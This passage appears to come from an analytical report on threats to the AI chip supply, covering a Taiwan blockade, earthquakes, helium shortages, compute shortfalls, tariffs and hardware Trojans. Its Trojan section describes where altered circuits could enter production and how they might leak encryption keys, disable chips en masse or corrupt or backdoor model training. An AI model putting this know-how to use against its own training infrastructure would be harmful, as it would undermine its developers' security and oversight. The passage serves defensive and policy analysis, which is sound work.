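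The proportional rule is a compromise, because companies with stockpiles would lose less, while a carmaker missing one irreplaceable chip could lose its whole output. If all production that depends on chips stopped, the war would cost more than 15 percent of world GDP. The economists chose a full year partly for simplicity. They think the war could plausibly last a few months, and they expect a blockade to end well before a year. The cost could also be higher than they estimate, because they leave out a likely Chinese ban on mineral exports and say that a crash in AI shares could be worse than the model implies.

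In January 2024, Bloomberg estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, according to The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*. The total has barely changed over two years in which the AI industry grew enormously, probably because most of it comes from cars, phones, machinery and trade. It is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to AI training. The 62 percent share is also too low for judging the effect on AI training, since TSMC makes nearly all frontier AI dies and most of its advanced factories are in Taiwan.

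Bloomberg and CSIS disagree about how much a blockade would harm Taiwan itself. Bloomberg estimates that Taiwan would lose 12.5 percent of its GDP over a year. CSIS estimates that if no ships got through, Taiwan would have a fifth of its normal electricity from week nine and no manufacturing. That would surely reduce GDP by more than Bloomberg's estimate. Bloomberg mostly tracks the loss of chips and trade, while CSIS tracks fuel.

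The difference affects how soon deliveries could resume. Bloomberg's economists say that restarting exports could take months if the factories had stood idle, and on CSIS's figures they would in any long and complete blockade. If the blockade lasted three months and the restart took two, customers could wait nine months for a steady supply, because new chips would need about four months to pass through production. Dies already finished when the blockade began would arrive sooner.

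Bloomberg considers both war and a total blockade unlikely for now. It thinks the most likely scenario is a rise in tension short of a major crisis, which would cost 0.2 percent of world GDP. CSIS studied the effects of a blockade but did not give a probability of one.

### Earthquakes

Strong earthquakes are common enough in Taiwan that TSMC has a record of recovering from them. The magnitude 7.2 earthquake (on Taiwan's scale) of April 3, 2024 was the island's strongest in 25 years. TSMC evacuated some factories, had more than 70 percent of its machines running again within ten hours, and later put its losses at about NT$3 billion. A weaker earthquake in January 2025 cost it about NT$5.3 billion because it struck nearer to the company's plants in Tainan. That larger loss is less than half a percent of TSMC's sales for the third quarter of 2026, which Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit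 hits new quarterly high* gives as NT$1.49 trillion.

This is good evidence about ordinary strong earthquakes but weak evidence about the worst possible one. A major rupture close to Tainan or Hsinchu could break machines as well as wafers, and ASML can't replace dozens of lithography machines quickly. The January 2025 earthquake began in Chiayi County, where TSMC has since been adding packaging capacity.

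### What the Iran war did to helium and natural gas

The war in Iran that began in February 2026 has tested the chip supply chain by reducing the supply of helium. Chipmakers use helium to keep wafers at a steady temperature during etching, and they often have no easy substitute. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium, which it separates from natural gas and ships through the Strait of Hormuz. The war closed the strait to most traffic. In March, Iranian strikes damaged Qatar's gas plant at Ras Laffan. Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI* reports that the damage cut the country's annual helium exports by 14 percent and could take five years to repair. Spot prices more than doubled, and Airgas, an American supplier, told one customer to expect no more than half its usual deliveries.

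Taiwan's chipmakers looked vulnerable to a helium shortage. They had bought nearly 88 percent of their rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*. The industry's helium stocks covered at least four to six weeks, according to *Irankriget kan skapa heliumbrist* on the Swedish electronics site etn.se. Helium is hard to store for long because it is transported as a very cold liquid that slowly boils away.

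The helium stocks should have run out by early summer, but chip production continued. *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) found that by the end of July, chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided any broad disruption by turning to American helium. In October, seven months after the Iranian strikes, *Helium is way more important than you might think* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the world was still short of helium. Yet TSMC's third-quarter sales in dollars were a record, 41 percent higher than a year before.

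Early in the war, AsianInvestor's *How will an Iran war-sparked helium shortage impact Asian chipmakers?* pointed to high inventories, recycling and other suppliers as protection against the shortage. Price probably helped too, because helium is such a small part of the cost of an advanced chip that chipmakers could outbid most other buyers. They now depend on the United States for helium, which adds to the control it already has over chip designs and chipmaking machines.

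The war disrupted energy supplies at the same time. QatarEnergy, the state gas company, stopped production at its main liquefied natural gas facility and suspended its delivery obligations. Taiwan generates about half its electricity from natural gas and had been buying roughly a third of that gas from Qatar. TSMC's sales show that no power shortage was serious enough to hold back its total output, though other companies and households may have paid heavily for replacement cargoes.

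Taiwan's factories coped when one supplier failed in 2026, but the ports were open then and money could solve most of the problem. A blockade would stop shipments of American helium and Australian gas along with everything else that arrives by sea, so the factories might not cope.

### A restriction by a supplier's government

A government can interrupt supply without damaging anything. In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export three chipmaking materials to South Korea, including a photoresist for EUV lithography. Korean factories kept running because Japan approved shipments and the companies drew on stocks and found other sources. Carmakers fared worse in 2025, when a Dutch-Chinese dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia held up supplies of very cheap chips.

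These cases suggest that a restriction usually begins with delay and the first weeks go to negotiation. A restriction can also end in a day, because nobody has to rebuild a factory. For AI chips, the most serious restriction would be a South Korean limit on HBM, since SK Hynix and Samsung together have over 80 percent of the market. South Korea has shown no sign of wanting to limit sales to American customers, who are a large part of its export business.

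### The last deliveries

How soon chip deliveries stop depends on which stage of production fails. If an earthquake stopped TSMC's logic factories but spared its packaging lines, customers could keep receiving chips for about 16 weeks, based on Epoch AI's production timings. If HBM production stopped, deliveries would stop after about eight weeks, plus however long the packagers' memory stocks lasted.

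A blockade of Taiwan would be the most abrupt interruption. It would strand dies, half-packaged processors and finished chips on the island, and customers would receive only what had already left. Some of that would still be in server plants in Mexico or the United States, where assembly and testing take weeks. Bloomberg's economists expect that chip inventories in general would run out within weeks.

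None of this would affect a training run in progress. Its chips are already in place, and engineers regularly save the model's state so they can replace a broken server and continue. People planning the next data center would be affected first.

### What one training run needs

Dividing a run's total operations by the useful speed of the chips gives its length:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

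Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that engineers achieve in practice. The H100, the Nvidia chip that was standard in 2023 and 2024, has a peak of about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and 40 percent is a realistic utilization for a well-run job. At that rate, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second and complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, often uses chips less efficiently. At 20 percent utilization, the same number of operations would take 58 days.

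For a large developer in 2026, 100,000 H100s is a modest number. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). (This unit counts other chips by the number of H100s that would match them.) Google's chips are adding to that stock quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which helps design and supply them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, 20 times the cluster in the example.

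Frontier runs have also turned out smaller than outsiders supposed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier, and many took considerably fewer operations. The figure includes training after the initial stage, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

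If deliveries halted, an established developer could still train a model like most of those released in 2026, and could do so every month with a fraction of its chips. But it would lose the chance to attempt much larger training runs. A run of 10^27 operations in 90 days needs about 320,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization, and one of 10^28 needs 3.2 million.

### How far capacity would fall behind

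If a developer planned to double its capacity every T months, then after m months without deliveries it is short of the plan by a factor of 2^(m/T). Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled about every nine months.

That figure is for new capacity, but the formula uses the growth of the whole installed base. The two rates are the same under steady exponential growth, because the base is the sum of past additions. Recent growth has not been perfectly steady. Additions grew about sixfold in 2023, and the base tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Tripling in a year means doubling about every seven and a half months, so nine months is a slightly cautious value for T. There are also weak signs of a further slowdown, which may only reflect the gap between two generations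 of Nvidia chips.

The same article estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, doubling every six months. The last column below adds a hypothetical slow-growing developer for comparison.

| Months without deliveries | World (T = 9) | Developer growing like OpenAI (T = 6) | Slow-growing developer (T = 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 times short | 1.4 | 1.1 |
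| 6 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 24 | 6.3 | 16 | 2.5 |

A three-month halt in chip deliveries would be a minor setback, comparable to a delayed product launch. If the halt lasted two years, the world would have less than a sixth of the computing power it had expected to have by then. Both periods are measured from the last delivery, which may come months after the event that caused the halt.

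The table assumes that deliveries stop completely. If factories outside Taiwan kept up a tenth of the planned deliveries, a base of 100 that was due to grow 2.5-fold in a year would reach 115 instead of 250. The planned base would then be 2.2 times the actual one, compared with 2.5 times after a complete halt. These deliveries would matter a lot to whoever got them, but they would hardly change the total.

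Fast growth would make a halt in chip supply somewhat easier to withstand, because the installed chips would be relatively new. When capacity doubles every nine months, about half of it is less than nine months old.

### Failures

During a halt in chip supplies, operators could not replace broken chips with new ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives unusually detailed figures on failures during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Faulty processors interrupted the run 148 times and faulty HBM 72 times. At that rate, about 9 percent of the chips would cause an interruption in a year. Permanent losses are probably lower, because operators can return some chips to service after a reset or repair.

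Even if 9 percent of the chips failed each year, 83 percent would still be working after two years. The world's shortfall would then be 7.7-fold, compared with 6.3-fold from missing growth alone. Failures would add little to the main problem as long as operators could also find the cheaper parts a server needs, such as power supplies, network links and pumps. Many of these come from the same region, and a halt in their supply could idle working processors. Operators would strip some servers for parts to keep others running.

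### Training or serving users

A developer needs chips to answer users, run experiments, and train the models it means to release. In Transformer's October 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You explains how these uses compete. OpenAI had about 500,000 processors at the start of 2025. A training run of 10^27 operations would have tied up around half of them for three months, which You calls "pretty irresponsible". By one estimate in the article, serving users took 44 percent of OpenAI's computing.

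Those numbers are old, and the fleets are much larger now, but the proportions can be used to test the claim that training would survive a halt. If a developer had a fixed stock of chips, with 44 percent of it in use for serving, and its users' demand kept doubling every nine months, serving would take 70 percent of the stock after six months. Before the end of the eleventh month it would take all of it, and training would stop even though every chip still worked.

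The developer wouldn't let that happen. It could raise prices, limit use, or serve people with smaller models that need fewer operations for each answer. But each of these steps would reduce revenue or quality, and competitors would try to take its customers. A weaker version of the claim still holds. A halt would leave enough chips for training, but the developer would have to turn away paying users to reserve them.

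Experiments would be the easiest thing to cut, but cutting them might also do the most damage. Developers find better training methods by trying many ideas in smaller runs. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to such methods rather than to more computing, though he says computing remains fundamental to the research, as the Chinese technology site ITHome reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Models would keep improving during a halt in chip supplies, because better methods can run on existing chips. But a developer that gave up its experiments to protect one big training run would lose the source of much of its progress.

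A halt would also limit how quickly developers could release much larger models. By You's calculation, releasing a model a hundred times larger every three years requires computing to grow about fivefold a year. At the present rate of 2.5-fold a year, the same increase takes five years. With no growth, developers could make that increase only by using more of their chips for a single training run and running it for longer.

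### Who would lose most

Under this formula, the developers that planned to grow fastest would fall furthest behind their plans. After a year, OpenAI would have a quarter of the compute it had planned. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic has probably been growing even faster. A company that had expected to grow slowly would have a much smaller shortfall, and so would gain on its rivals.

New entrants would be even worse off. A start-up that owns no chips would have to rent them from companies that do, just after chips had become scarce. The same goes for universities and for governments that want national AI projects.

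Some developers could soften this by paying more to rent computing. Epoch AI has found that most of the world's AI computing is used outside the leading AI developers, and OpenAI or Anthropic could outbid many of the businesses now renting it. That would work best in the first year, when the developers' shortfalls would still be two- or fourfold. It also depends on whether the owners are willing to rent. Google, Microsoft and Amazon own much of the stock and build their own models, so in a long shortage each would have to decide how much to keep for itself. Google looks the safest of the frontier developers here because it has both chips and a cloud business.

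If an interruption were confined to Taiwan, Chinese developers would still get new chips from SMIC's 7-nanometre lines, which don't depend on TSMC, while American developers would receive few or none. But those lines have little capacity, and in Bloomberg's war scenario supply disruptions leave Chinese industry short of chips too.

The financial effects of an interruption could arrive first. Share prices and investment in the United States depend heavily on expectations of AI growth, and a halt in chip supplies would upset those expectations on its first day. Owners of working chips could charge more for them. A developer that needed to raise money every few months might find no one willing to lend.

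### What the companies tell investors

In its annual report for fiscal year 2025, Nvidia lists Taiwan and South Korea among the places where the manufacture of its components is concentrated, and warns that conflict there could disrupt its operations. It also lists the lack of guaranteed supply as a risk of relying on other companies' factories. Nvidia places orders it can't cancel far in advance to secure capacity when TSMC is busy, but those orders wouldn't protect it if TSMC shut down.

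Anthropic filed a registration statement on October 26, 2026, ahead of selling shares to the public. In passages quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic warns TSMC disruptions could hit AI chip supply, threaten business*, it warned that a conflict, blockade, trade restriction or natural disaster affecting Taiwan could severely disrupt the world's supply of advanced chips. Anthropic said the effects could last for years, according to udn's *Anthropic IPO說明書曝光 點出晶片在台生產風險大*. It added that factories elsewhere, including in the United States, might not reduce the risk much "within the foreseeable future". TSMC had already been unable at times to meet full demand, which left Anthropic short of chips when it needed them. The filing covers both processors and memory, and Chen (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center*, notes that most of the few suppliers involved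 are in East Asia.

The filing helps show how Anthropic is exposed to a disruption, but it isn't evidence that one is likely. It gives no probability for any of these events, and companies have good legal reasons to list every risk they can think of. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for its computing, and that it warned that large cloud providers could favour their own competing models when they allocate capacity. udn's *Anthropic上市文件近百頁談風險 從台積電供應到AI威脅人類生存* reports that Anthropic also acknowledged that if a major data center failed, the remaining ones might not easily take over its work.

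Anthropic's costs are largely fixed, while its revenue rises and falls with use. It has also made large long-term commitments to pay for computing and infrastructure, and according to NDTV Profit it warned that slower growth than expected could strain its cash and raise the risk of default under its financing agreements. A halt would reduce Anthropic's bills along with its growth if its contracts require payment only for computing it receives. Otherwise, it would have to cover some payments from the revenue of a fleet that had stopped growing.

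## The risk of compromised chips

An altered chip is harder to notice than a halt in deliveries, because it could arrive on time, pass its tests and work normally for years. Researchers call a deliberate, hidden change to a circuit a hardware Trojan. Many Trojans stay dormant until a trigger sets them off, such as a counter reaching a certain value, so ordinary testing tends to miss them.

### Where a change could enter

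An AI chip begins as code that describes its circuits. The designer adds ready-made blocks from other companies, and software turns the combined design into a layout, the file that shows the foundry where every shape on the chip goes. A dishonest employee, a tampered block or compromised design software could introduce a Trojan at this stage. Comparing the finished chip with its layout would not reveal the Trojan, because the layout would contain it too.

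The designer then sends the layout to the foundry, which makes the masks. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) lists several people who could alter the layout on the way: someone who intercepts the file, a hacker who breaks into the foundry's storage or submission portal, or a single employee with access to the files. An attacker with more control over the factory could also change the doping, the traces of other elements that determine how a transistor behaves, without changing the transistor's visible shape.

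During packaging, an attacker could substitute a die. The base die of an HBM stack would be an attractive target because all data entering or leaving the memory passes through it. After packaging, an attacker could target the firmware, the chip's built-in software. AI chips normally accept only firmware with the designer's cryptographic signature, so the attacker would need the signing key, a flaw in the signature check or the designer's help. Server assembly is easier to reach because a server board carries many smaller chips, including a controller that lets operators restart the machine remotely, and an attacker could tamper with one of these without access to TSMC.

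Owners can replace bad firmware once they know about it, but they can't repair a malicious circuit. They can sometimes stop using the part of the chip that contains it.

### What an altered chip could do

According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), a Trojan in a GPU or TPU could extract information, corrupt a model or plant a backdoor in it. Some of these attacks are harder than others to carry out in a training cluster.

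An attacker using a compromised chip to leak secrets is more likely to target encryption keys than the model itself. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 2 terabytes. A hidden channel sending a kilobyte per second would need about 63 years to leak it. At a megabyte per second it would need 23 days, and an operator who watches outgoing traffic might well notice. Each chip also holds only a small part of the model during training. An encryption key is only about 32 bytes, and it might let an attacker get the model by ordinary hacking.

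Making a chip fail on command is technically simpler. One dead chip would do little harm, since engineers routinely replace broken ones. But thousands failing on the same day would do much more, especially if the attacker chose a day when replacements could not leave Taiwan.

A compromised chip could easily corrupt training results, but it would be hard to do this in a way that is useful to an attacker. Even uncompromised chips sometimes miscalculate without reporting an error, and Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected interruptions in its Llama 3 training run to this. Operators therefore already look for chips that produce wrong results. To give a model a particular hidden behaviour, a Trojan would need some way to identify what the numbers passing through the chip represent. Tampering with the training data would probably be easier.

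### What researchers have built

The most direct demonstration is a chip made for *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2021). The researchers played the role of one dishonest foundry employee who has a customer's finished layout and no other information about the design. They used a standard engineering tool for late corrections to add a Trojan to each of four encryption circuits, then had the chip manufactured at 65 nanometres. When a circuit finishes encrypting, its Trojan varies the chip's power use in a pattern that reveals the key. The attack worked on every sample they tested, and inserting the Trojan took a little over an hour.

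That is alarmingly quick, but an attacker would still need to measure the power use, either with instruments close to the chip or by controlling a sensor already in the server. The 65-nanometre process is also about twenty years old.

Other researchers have attacked AI hardware directly. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) showed that a Trojan in a wireless device could leak the weights of four different AI models through a hidden radio channel. Data-center processors have no radio, so the method doesn't carry over directly. *FINN-Tro* (2026) describes a Trojan inserted at the design stage, when software converts a neural network into a circuit. The Trojan made the network less accurate on a small test board, with almost no loss of speed, and the design checks didn't catch it. The original model and its weights were unchanged,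 so inspecting them would not have revealed the Trojan either.

None of these experiments involved a frontier AI chip or a training cluster. They are good evidence that the basic attacks work, but they reveal little about how hard it would be to carry one out unnoticed at TSMC.

### Comparing finished chips with their designs

A buyer who suspects that a chip has been compromised can grind it down from the back, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare the images with the layout, though this destroys the chip. Most of a digital chip consists of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform one simple operation, so software can check whether each cell looks like the one in the layout.

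In 2023 a team led by Endres Puschner published images of four chips, along with layouts that differed from them in a few places. Dorschel and colleagues went back to those images with a new method, which compares the positions of the tiny vertical connections in each cell. Both teams looked for six swapped cells per chip:

| Process | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found by the new method | False alarms with the new method |
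|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The earlier method found 21 of the 24 swaps, and the new one found all 24. Each false alarm is a cell that a person would have to check by hand. At 28 nanometres the new method flagged 97 cells, and about one in sixteen was a real swap. At 65 nanometres it did much worse because it mistook bright spots in the images for connections.

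A perfect score on 24 swaps is limited evidence of reliability, because a method that caught only 88 percent of swaps would still find all 24 about one time in twenty. The swaps were also random, whereas a competent attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues searched for such cells and found some in all four chips. At 28 nanometres, five pairs of cells had identical patterns of connections but did different things. In most of these pairs, one cell passes a signal on unchanged and the other reverses it.

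The researchers then designed, but did not manufacture, a small processor in which swapping two cells at 28 nanometres, or three at 65, made the chip treat every program as fully trusted. They also found a defence, which is to leave the lookalike cells out of the design from the start. For the 28-nanometre processor, this increased area by only 0.013 percent and power use by only 0.022 percent. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced.

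Frontier AI chips use processes several generations newer than any in the study. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become harder to tell apart as they shrink. Their results at 40 and 28 nanometres are consistent with this, but one comparison is weak evidence of a trend. Each Blackwell die also has roughly 100 billion transistors, so even a very low false-alarm rate would leave many cells to check.

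### How many chips to inspect

Because inspection destroys the chip, buyers can examine only a sample. If a fraction f of the chips is altered and the buyer inspects n of them perfectly, the chance of missing every altered chip is:

(1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the chips are altered, a buyer needs to destroy about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of finding an altered one. If only ten chips in a cluster of 100,000 are altered, destroying 300 would miss them all 97 percent of the time. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a foundry could deliberately alter only part of a batch by using a second set of masks.

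The large size of AI dies makes it harder to tamper with only some of them. A mask for small chips holds many copies of the design, and an attacker could alter just one. A Blackwell die nearly fills the area that a lithography machine can expose at once, so each mask holds a single copy, and any change to the mask appears in every die made with it. Altering only some dies would require another set of masks, which costs millions of dollars and is hard to hide in a busy factory. If every die has the change, inspecting one is enough, provided the inspection can detect it.

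Tests that leave the chip intact are cheaper but weaker. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) explains that routine screening gives limited protection against changes that preserve a chip's normal behaviour, and that screening every part thoroughly is infeasible.

### Has anyone done it?

There is no publicly established case of anyone deliberately altering a chip at a leading foundry. This is only moderate evidence that it hasn't happened, since few buyers check for alterations and an intelligence agency that found one might keep it secret.

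The best-known allegation is about server assembly. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on server boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. Outside investigators hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a further article in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced one of the boards.

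Governments have tampered with equipment later in the supply chain. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe the US National Security Agency intercepting network equipment in transit and installing surveillance implants before sending it on. In 2024 Israel put explosives in pagers that it sold to Hezbollah through front companies. In both operations the attacker could choose the victim. This is difficult at a foundry because people there may not know which customer will end up with a given die.

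### Trusted suppliers and the federal ban

The US Defense Department has dealt with the problem mainly by choosing who makes its chips. Its trusted-foundry program began in 2004 with an IBM contract, and the department now accredits designers, mask makers, foundries and packagers. It generally requires an accredited supplier for chips custom-made for military use. The program relies on vetted staff and secure facilities, so it does not need to take every chip apart.

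The US defense program that accredits chip foundries does little for frontier AI. Its main foundry, GlobalFoundries, which took over IBM's factories in 2015, stopped developing 7-nanometre chips in 2018, so it can't make the chips that AI developers need. In 2024 the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion to make more advanced chips, but these are for military use. AI developers buy commercial processors from Nvidia, Google and others, and no rule requires those companies to use an accredited foundry.

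Starting on December 23, 2027, Section 5949 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023 will ban federal purchases of products containing chips from certain Chinese companies. Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) lists them as SMIC, CXMT and the flash memory maker YMTC. The FAR Council, which writes the government's purchasing rules, proposed regulations for the ban on February 17, 2026 and took comments until April 20. It does not appear to have issued a final rule.

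The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) justifies the ban partly by the risk of tampering. The council argues that adversaries have many opportunities to add backdoors during production, and that the risks become much harder to find and fix once a chip is inside a product. Under the proposal, suppliers would have to make a reasonable inquiry into where their chips came from, certify the result, and report any banned chip within 72 hours of finding it. These requirements check paperwork, so they could catch a CXMT memory chip in a server but not a Trojan in a chip from an approved company.

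Agencies don't have to remove equipment they already own, and commercial products with no alternative source are exempt until December 23, 2028. More importantly, the ban applies only to what the government buys. It doesn't cover an AI company training a model for its own customers, although a cloud company that sells to federal agencies may have to check the servers it uses to provide that service. TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron aren't on the list, so even a developer that followed the ban voluntarily could keep buying the same AI chips. The ICTS rules do cover private purchases, but only of technology with links to foreign adversaries.

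### China's suspicions about Nvidia

China has the same worry about American chips. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks". The regulator's statement, quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), gave two reasons. American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia already had mature technology to track chips and shut them down remotely. The statement cited three Chinese data and security laws but no technical evidence.

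Nvidia denied the accusation the same day and replied at greater length in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which says its processors contain none of the three and argues that governments shouldn't require them, because hackers could use a built-in switch too. It cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found serious flaws.

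Nvidia has since done more to track its chips. In late November 2026 it said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies where chips are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors. The customer installs the software, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explains, and it can estimate a chip's location from network delays. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* cites a TechCrunch report that the tool sends no data directly to Nvidia. So the regulator was right that tracking is feasible. But an open tool that the owner installs differs from a hidden circuit, and it is not evidence that the chips can be shut down remotely.

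The accusation also came during a trade dispute, just after Washington had agreed to let H20 sales resume, and China had its own reasons to steer buyers toward domestic chips. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China now allows imports of the newer H200 only case by case. Still, China's technical problem is harder than America's. An American developer can at least compare a Taiwanese-made die with a design from an American company. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that a buyer who also distrusts the designer must check that the design itself has no backdoor, and China doesn't have Nvidia's design files.

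### Tampering compared with a halt in supply

Loss of supply is a more likely danger than compromised chips. Earthquakes and export restrictions have already interrupted chip deliveries, and a blockade doesn't require secret access to a factory. A foundry Trojan requires an insider or a very good hacker, detailed engineering work, and planning many months before the chip reaches a customer. TSMC also has a strong incentive to prevent one, since its business depends on customers trusting it with their designs. Insiders are still a problem. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people with stealing secrets about TSMC's 2-nanometre process. Copying files is easier than altering a product that hundreds of engineers will test, but it requires some of the same access.

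A successful Trojan could be worse than a halt in deliveries in one respect. If deliveries stopped, developers could keep using the chips they had already installed. But if engineers found a dangerous circuit in a widely used processor and couldn't work around it, owners might have to switch off chips they were already using. About two-thirds of the AI computing capacity that existed at the end of 2025 had arrived during that year, so losing confidence in a single year's deliveries could suddenly undo a year of growth.

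For most developers, firmware and servers deserve attention before the silicon. Attackers can get to them more easily, and the defences are affordable: checking signatures, limiting outgoing traffic and controlling who handles the machines. Limiting outgoing traffic would also make it harder for even an undetected Trojan in the processor to send anything out.

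## Import restrictions under Section 232

In January 2026, the president ordered a 25 percent tariff on chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, but it is so narrow that it doesn't apply to the chips frontier developers mostly train on. He also announced plans for a much broader tariff, which he had not imposed by late November.

### From investigation to action

A Section 232 case starts when the Commerce Department investigates whether imports of a product threaten national security. Another department or a company can request an investigation, or Commerce can open one itself. Commerce must consult the Secretary of Defense, who assesses how much of the product the military needs if asked. The U.S. Code gives Commerce 270 days from the start of the investigation to report to the president. Commerce must consider the health of domestic industries as well as defense needs,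 so "national security" here includes many ordinary economic concerns.

The president can act only if Commerce finds a threat. He then has 90 days to decide whether he agrees and what to do, and normally another 15 days to put the decision into effect. He must also explain the decision to Congress in writing.

The president may choose to negotiate first. According to govinfo's *Trade Expansion Act of 1962*, an official compilation of the statute, he has 180 days to reach an agreement limiting the imports. If he doesn't reach one, or it doesn't work, he must take whatever other actions he "deems necessary" to adjust the imports. If he decides that no further action is needed, he must publish his reasons. Congress has a special procedure for cancelling these measures when they concern oil, but for chips it would have to pass an ordinary law, which the president could veto.

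The chip case met its early deadlines. Commerce opened the investigation on April 1, 2025 and reported 265 days later, on December 22. The president acted 23 days after that, on January 14, 2026. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions On Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026) points out that Commerce never precisely defined the scope of its investigation, which ranged from bare wafers to leading-edge chips and the machines that make them. The president can therefore widen the tariff considerably without a new investigation.

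The statute requires Commerce to publish its report but sets no deadline. In March 2026 the report was still not public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Outsiders therefore had to rely on the president's summary of the evidence.

### What "adjust the imports" means

The president may act to "adjust the imports" of a product, a phrase the statute does not define. The leading case, *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), concerned oil. Presidents had limited oil imports by quota since 1959. President Nixon switched to licence fees in 1973, and President Ford raised them in 1975. Several states and utility companies sued, arguing that "adjusting" imports meant limiting their quantity directly, and that a fee was a tax, which only Congress could impose.

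The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the fees. Section 232 covers imports that are dangerous because of their quantity or their circumstances, so the Court saw no reason to confine the president to limits on quantity. A fee can also reduce imports, as a quota can. The Court considered the president's power limited, because he needs Commerce's finding first and the statute lists factors for him to weigh. It also warned that its decision did not cover every measure with "even a remote impact on imports".

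That reading is still good law. When the Court held in February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, it contrasted IEEPA with Section 232, which does authorize them.

Courts have mostly sided with the president in later cases. In *American Institute for International Steel v. United States* (2020), steel importers argued that Section 232 is unconstitutional because it gives the president too much of Congress's power. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for trade cases, ruled that *Algonquin* had already settled the question. In *Transpacific Steel v. United States* (2021), the same court ruled that he could double a tariff on Turkish steel months after the statutory deadlines had passed, because he was continuing a plan he had adopted in time. It applied the same reasoning to tariffs on products made from steel, such as nails, in *PrimeSource v. United States* (2023). In *USP Holdings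 v. United States* (2022), it rejected the argument that a threat to national security must be imminent.

The best-known defeat for a president under Section 232 came in 1980, when a federal district court blocked President Carter's gasoline program in *Independent Gasoline Marketers Council v. Duncan*. To reduce gasoline use, Carter had put a fee on imported crude oil and designed it so that the cost would fall on all gasoline, including gasoline from American oil. The court held that the program's effect on imports was too indirect and that Section 232 does not allow general controls on goods produced at home. Duncan was only a trial court decision, but its reasoning fits the warning in *Algonquin*.

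### Quotas, licences and bans on AI chips

Quotas are the legally safest use of Section 232 after tariffs. Even the challengers in *Algonquin* accepted that the president could impose them. In 2018 President Trump limited imports of South Korean steel to 70 percent of their recent average volume. The filing instructions in U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *GUIDANCE*, issued for the chip tariff, already include a line for a Section 232 quota.

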